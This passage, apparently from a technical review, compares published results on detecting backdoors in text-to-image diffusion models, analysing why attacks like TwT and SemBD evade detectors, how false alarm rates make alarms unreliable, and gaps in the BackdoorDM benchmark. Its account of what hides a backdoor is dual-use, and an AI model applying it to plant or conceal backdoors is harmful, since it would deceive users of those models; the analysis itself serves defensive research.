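Li and colleagues may also have set up T2IShield differently. Their paper doesn't specify which of T2IShield's two detectors they used or at what threshold. They report scores between 81.3% and 85.5% on four very different attacks. On one of these, BadT2I, they report 84.8%, while Chen and colleagues measured accuracies of 52.0% and 51.3% for the two detectors. Such uniform results might come from a threshold or classifier adapted to the new test data.

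The triggered prompts may also have been easier to recognise. Li and colleagues used "beautiful cat" as the trigger and based their prompts on a collection of real users' prompts. NaviT2I's accuracy on EvilEdit was also unusually high in their tests, at 94.8%, compared with 54.3% in Chen and colleagues' tests and 71.7% in those of its own developers. Since NaviT2I and T2IShield work quite differently but both did better here, a difference in the altered model or the prompts seems likely too.

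AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it should show whether the threshold was responsible. But in Li and colleagues' 25 comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, AUROC and accuracy never differ by more than 1.1 points, which is odd. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with T2IShield's AUROC of 85.8% would have an accuracy of at most about 78%. One possible explanation is that Li and colleagues calculated AUROC from the detectors' final yes-or-no outputs instead of their scores, which would make it depend on the threshold.

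Evasion rates can vary a lot within one study, even when the attack's success rate is stable. Chen and colleagues repeated their SemBD tests with six random seeds, and the attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time with every seed. Depending on the seed, T2IShield's norm detector caught 12.0% to 36.4% of triggered prompts, and NaviT2I caught 11.0% to 19.5%. The paper's introduction gives a range of 2% to 25.8% for the detectors, but that range covers different detectors in the main test, not the variation between seeds.

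Until someone tests these detectors on the same copies of the altered models, users should assume that T2IShield misses most of EvilEdit's triggered prompts. Even when a paper reports high accuracy, defenders still have to measure false alarms on their own models.

### What hides the attack

Papers on triggers without a fixed token often attribute an attack's stealth to its trigger. Researchers can test this by removing one part of the attack at a time and rerunning the detectors. Zhang and colleagues did this with TwT, removing either attention matching (the training goal that disguises its attention maps) or the harmless sentences that nearly match its trigger.

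| Version of TwT | T2IShield, norm | T2IShield, covariance | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.75% in the main test, 14.5% in this one |
| Without near matches | 3.5% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Without attention matching | Nearly 100% | – | – |

All three versions use a sentence structure as the trigger. The structure alone gave almost no protection against the norm detector, and attention matching was responsible for nearly all the evasion. Removing the near matches made no real difference to T2IShield's results, but UFID then caught every triggered prompt.

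So the sentence structure alone didn't keep UFID from detecting the attack either. Zhang and colleagues report two different UFID results for the complete attack without explaining the difference. Both are below the 15.42% of prompts that UFID flagged on a clean model, so UFID fails to detect the complete attack whichever result is correct.

SemBD's evasion of T2IShield likewise came mostly from its target, since T2IShield's two detectors flagged 98% to 100% of triggered prompts when the target was a single object. The covariance detector's 98% is the stronger result, because its 88.0% accuracy implies false alarms on about 22% of harmless prompts, compared with about 39% for the norm detector.

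NaviT2I still caught only 34.0% of the triggered prompts in that test, which used a semantic trigger with a single object as the target. In the same study, it caught even fewer EvilEdit prompts, 22.19%, although EvilEdit's trigger is a fixed phrase. The comparison is fairly direct because the implied false alarm rate was about 13.6% in both cases. The EvilEdit result weakens one possible explanation for the semantic trigger's misses, that a scene spreads its influence over several words.

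EvilEdit and SemBD both alter the projection matrices in cross-attention, and NaviT2I may have trouble with backdoors planted there, whatever the trigger is. To isolate the trigger's effect on detection, researchers would have to plant a fixed phrase and a semantic trigger by the same method, with the same target, and compare the detection rates. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues made that comparison.

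The experiment with single-object targets also included TwT, and its TwT results look incompatible with those in the paper's main comparison. T2IShield's norm and covariance detectors caught 99.0% and 93.5% of TwT's triggered prompts in the single-object experiment, but 4.0% and 0.2% in the main comparison.

The obvious difference between the two experiments is the target. TwT's original targets include scenes such as a man with a rifle hunting in a forest, and a single object could produce more uniform attention maps. However, TwT's attention matching is supposed to disguise uniform maps, so it may not have worked properly in the second experiment. The 99.0% rate is close to the nearly 100% that Zhang and colleagues found without the matching, and Chen and colleagues call the matching "sensitive and costly".

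The false alarms also suggest that something besides the target changed. The norm detector's implied false alarm rate rose from about 22% in the main comparison to about 91%, so the second altered model apparently produced similar maps for nearly every prompt, harmless or not. The covariance detector could still tell harmless prompts from the others, with 83.0% accuracy. Chen and colleagues don't explain why the two sets of results differ. The rise from 4.0% to 99.0% is therefore weak evidence of how the target affects TwT, while the equivalent change in SemBD is much clearer evidence.

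### How many alarms are real

A detection rate is the share of triggered prompts that a detector flags, but the person running the detector sees only the alarms and has to decide which are real. If a service receives 10,000 prompts and 1% contain the trigger, which is a high estimate for most real services, then 100 prompts are triggered and 9,900 are harmless.

If 100 of 10,000 prompts contained a trigger, NaviT2I would catch 12 of them at the 12% detection rate it achieved on SemBD. It flagged 9.76% of prompts on a clean model, and at that rate it would also flag about 966 of the 9,900 harmless prompts. Only 1.2% of its roughly 978 alarms would then be real. Picking prompts at random would find a triggered one 1% of the time, so the alarms would be almost no help.

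In general, if p is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, the share of alarms that are real is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The table applies this formula to several of Chen and colleagues' results for NaviT2I. Any implied false alarm rate is calculated from the detection rate and accuracy.

| Attack and source of the false alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
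|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemBD, clean model | 12.0% | 9.76% | 12 | 966 | 1.2% |
| SemBD, implied | 12.0% | 7.0% | 12 | 693 | 1.7% |
| VillanDiffusion, clean model | 99.0% | 9.76% | 99 | 966 | 9.3% |
| VillanDiffusion, implied | 99.0% | 2.6% | 99 | 257 | 27.8% |
| TwT, implied | 82.95% | 84.0% | 83 | 8,311 | 1.0% |

If 1% of prompts contain a trigger, a detector that catches 99% of them but also flags 9.76% of harmless prompts will produce more than nine false alarms in every ten. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 1%, or to about 0.12% at SemBD's detection rate of 12%.

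Every alarm on a clean model is false, so the clean-model figures can be treated as false alarm rates. The operator needs the rate for the model in use, which may differ because a backdoor can change how a model handles harmless prompts. For SemBD, the clean model is a reasonable substitute with three of the four detectors. The implied rates are 7.0% for NaviT2I (9.76% on the clean model) and 11.8% and 5.0% for T2IShield's two detectors (11.41% and 5.39% on the clean model). For UFID, the implied rate is about 41%, more than twice the clean model's 18.65%.

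TwT is the most misleading case. Chen and colleagues describe it as "highly detectable" by NaviT2I, which flagged 82.95% of its triggered prompts. But NaviT2I's accuracy was 49.5%, no better than chance, so it must also have flagged about 84% of the harmless prompts. In the tests of SET, the detector that scales attention, NaviT2I did little better than chance on TwT, with an AUROC of 54.9%. The two studies therefore agree, although the detection rate and the AUROC seem to conflict.

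### Models and triggers outside the tests

Most of the evidence on detection comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and SDXL. Zhang and colleagues tested TwT on 1.4. Chen and colleagues measured SemBD's success and image quality on both 1.5 and SDXL, but reported detection rates only for 1.5. On SDXL, SemBD succeeded 99.82% of the time on average across six seeds, and incomplete versions of the scene triggered it more often than on 1.5 in several categories. Its evasion rates on 1.5 may not apply to SDXL.

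Li and colleagues are among the few to test detectors on generators that use a transformer in place of the older kind of denoising network, namely Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α. On PixArt-α, NDDL was 92.3% accurate, NaviT2I 85.5% and UFID 52.5%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, UFID was 42.2% accurate, which is worse than guessing. The study used only fixed strings as triggers, so it provides no evidence on whether these detectors would find a syntactic or semantic trigger in a newer model.

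*BackdoorDM* found that most attacks were less successful on Stable Diffusion 2.0 than on 1.5, possibly in part because 2.0 has a different text encoder. Outside researchers cannot plant a test backdoor in a company's closed generator, so published rates for open models are only an indirect guide to commercial services.

Success rates also usually describe the model as the attacker released it. Zhang and colleagues trained the text encoders of backdoored models on ordinary captions for 500 steps. Rickrolling still succeeded 93.75% of the time, but VillanDiffusion fell to 71.25%, EvilEdit to 12.25% and BadT2I to 12.0%. Some users who customise a downloaded model may therefore weaken a backdoor without knowing it. TwT and SemBD survived clean training much better.

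A shared benchmark could remove many of these differences between studies. *BackdoorDM* puts nine attacks and four defences into one software framework. It sorts targets into five types: a fixed image, an added patch, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style. It also defines common measures of how well the trigger works, how well the model handles ordinary prompts, and how much time and data the attack needs.

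The benchmark evaluates images mainly with the AI model GPT-4o, which answers yes-or-no questions about each one. For an ordinary image of a furry cat in an orange suitcase, for example, it answers separate questions about the cat, its fur, the suitcase, the colour and whether the cat is inside. Four correct details out of five give a score of 80%. For triggered images, GPT-4o checks whether the target is present and whether the rest of the request is still there. The second check distinguishes a backdoor that only swaps a dog for a cat from one that also leaves out the requested street and weather.

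Even with the same software, the measured success rate depends on what judges the images. *BackdoorDM* scores object replacements with two judges, one of them an image classifier, and EvilEdit's success rate is 37.1% with one and 61.1% with the other. EvilEdit's original paper and Chen and colleagues both report 100%, and Zhang and colleagues report 75.75%. A reader who sees only one of these figures could conclude that EvilEdit nearly always works or that it usually fails.

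*BackdoorDM* also covers only some of the detectors. Its four defences include textual perturbation and T2IShield, but not UFID or NaviT2I. It uses T2IShield to remove backdoors rather than to detect them, so it can't settle the disagreement over how many of EvilEdit's prompts T2IShield detects.

The benchmark's larger gap is that its text triggers are all fixed strings, so it has no word pairs that can appear separately, no sentence structures, and no meanings, emotions or styles. Adding these attacks would also require adding a false trigger rate, which the benchmark lacks. Its accuracy score for ordinary prompts probably wouldn't reveal that a backdoor meant for "professor" and "cinematic" often responds to "professor" alone, or that SemBD on SDXL sometimes fires without the cat.
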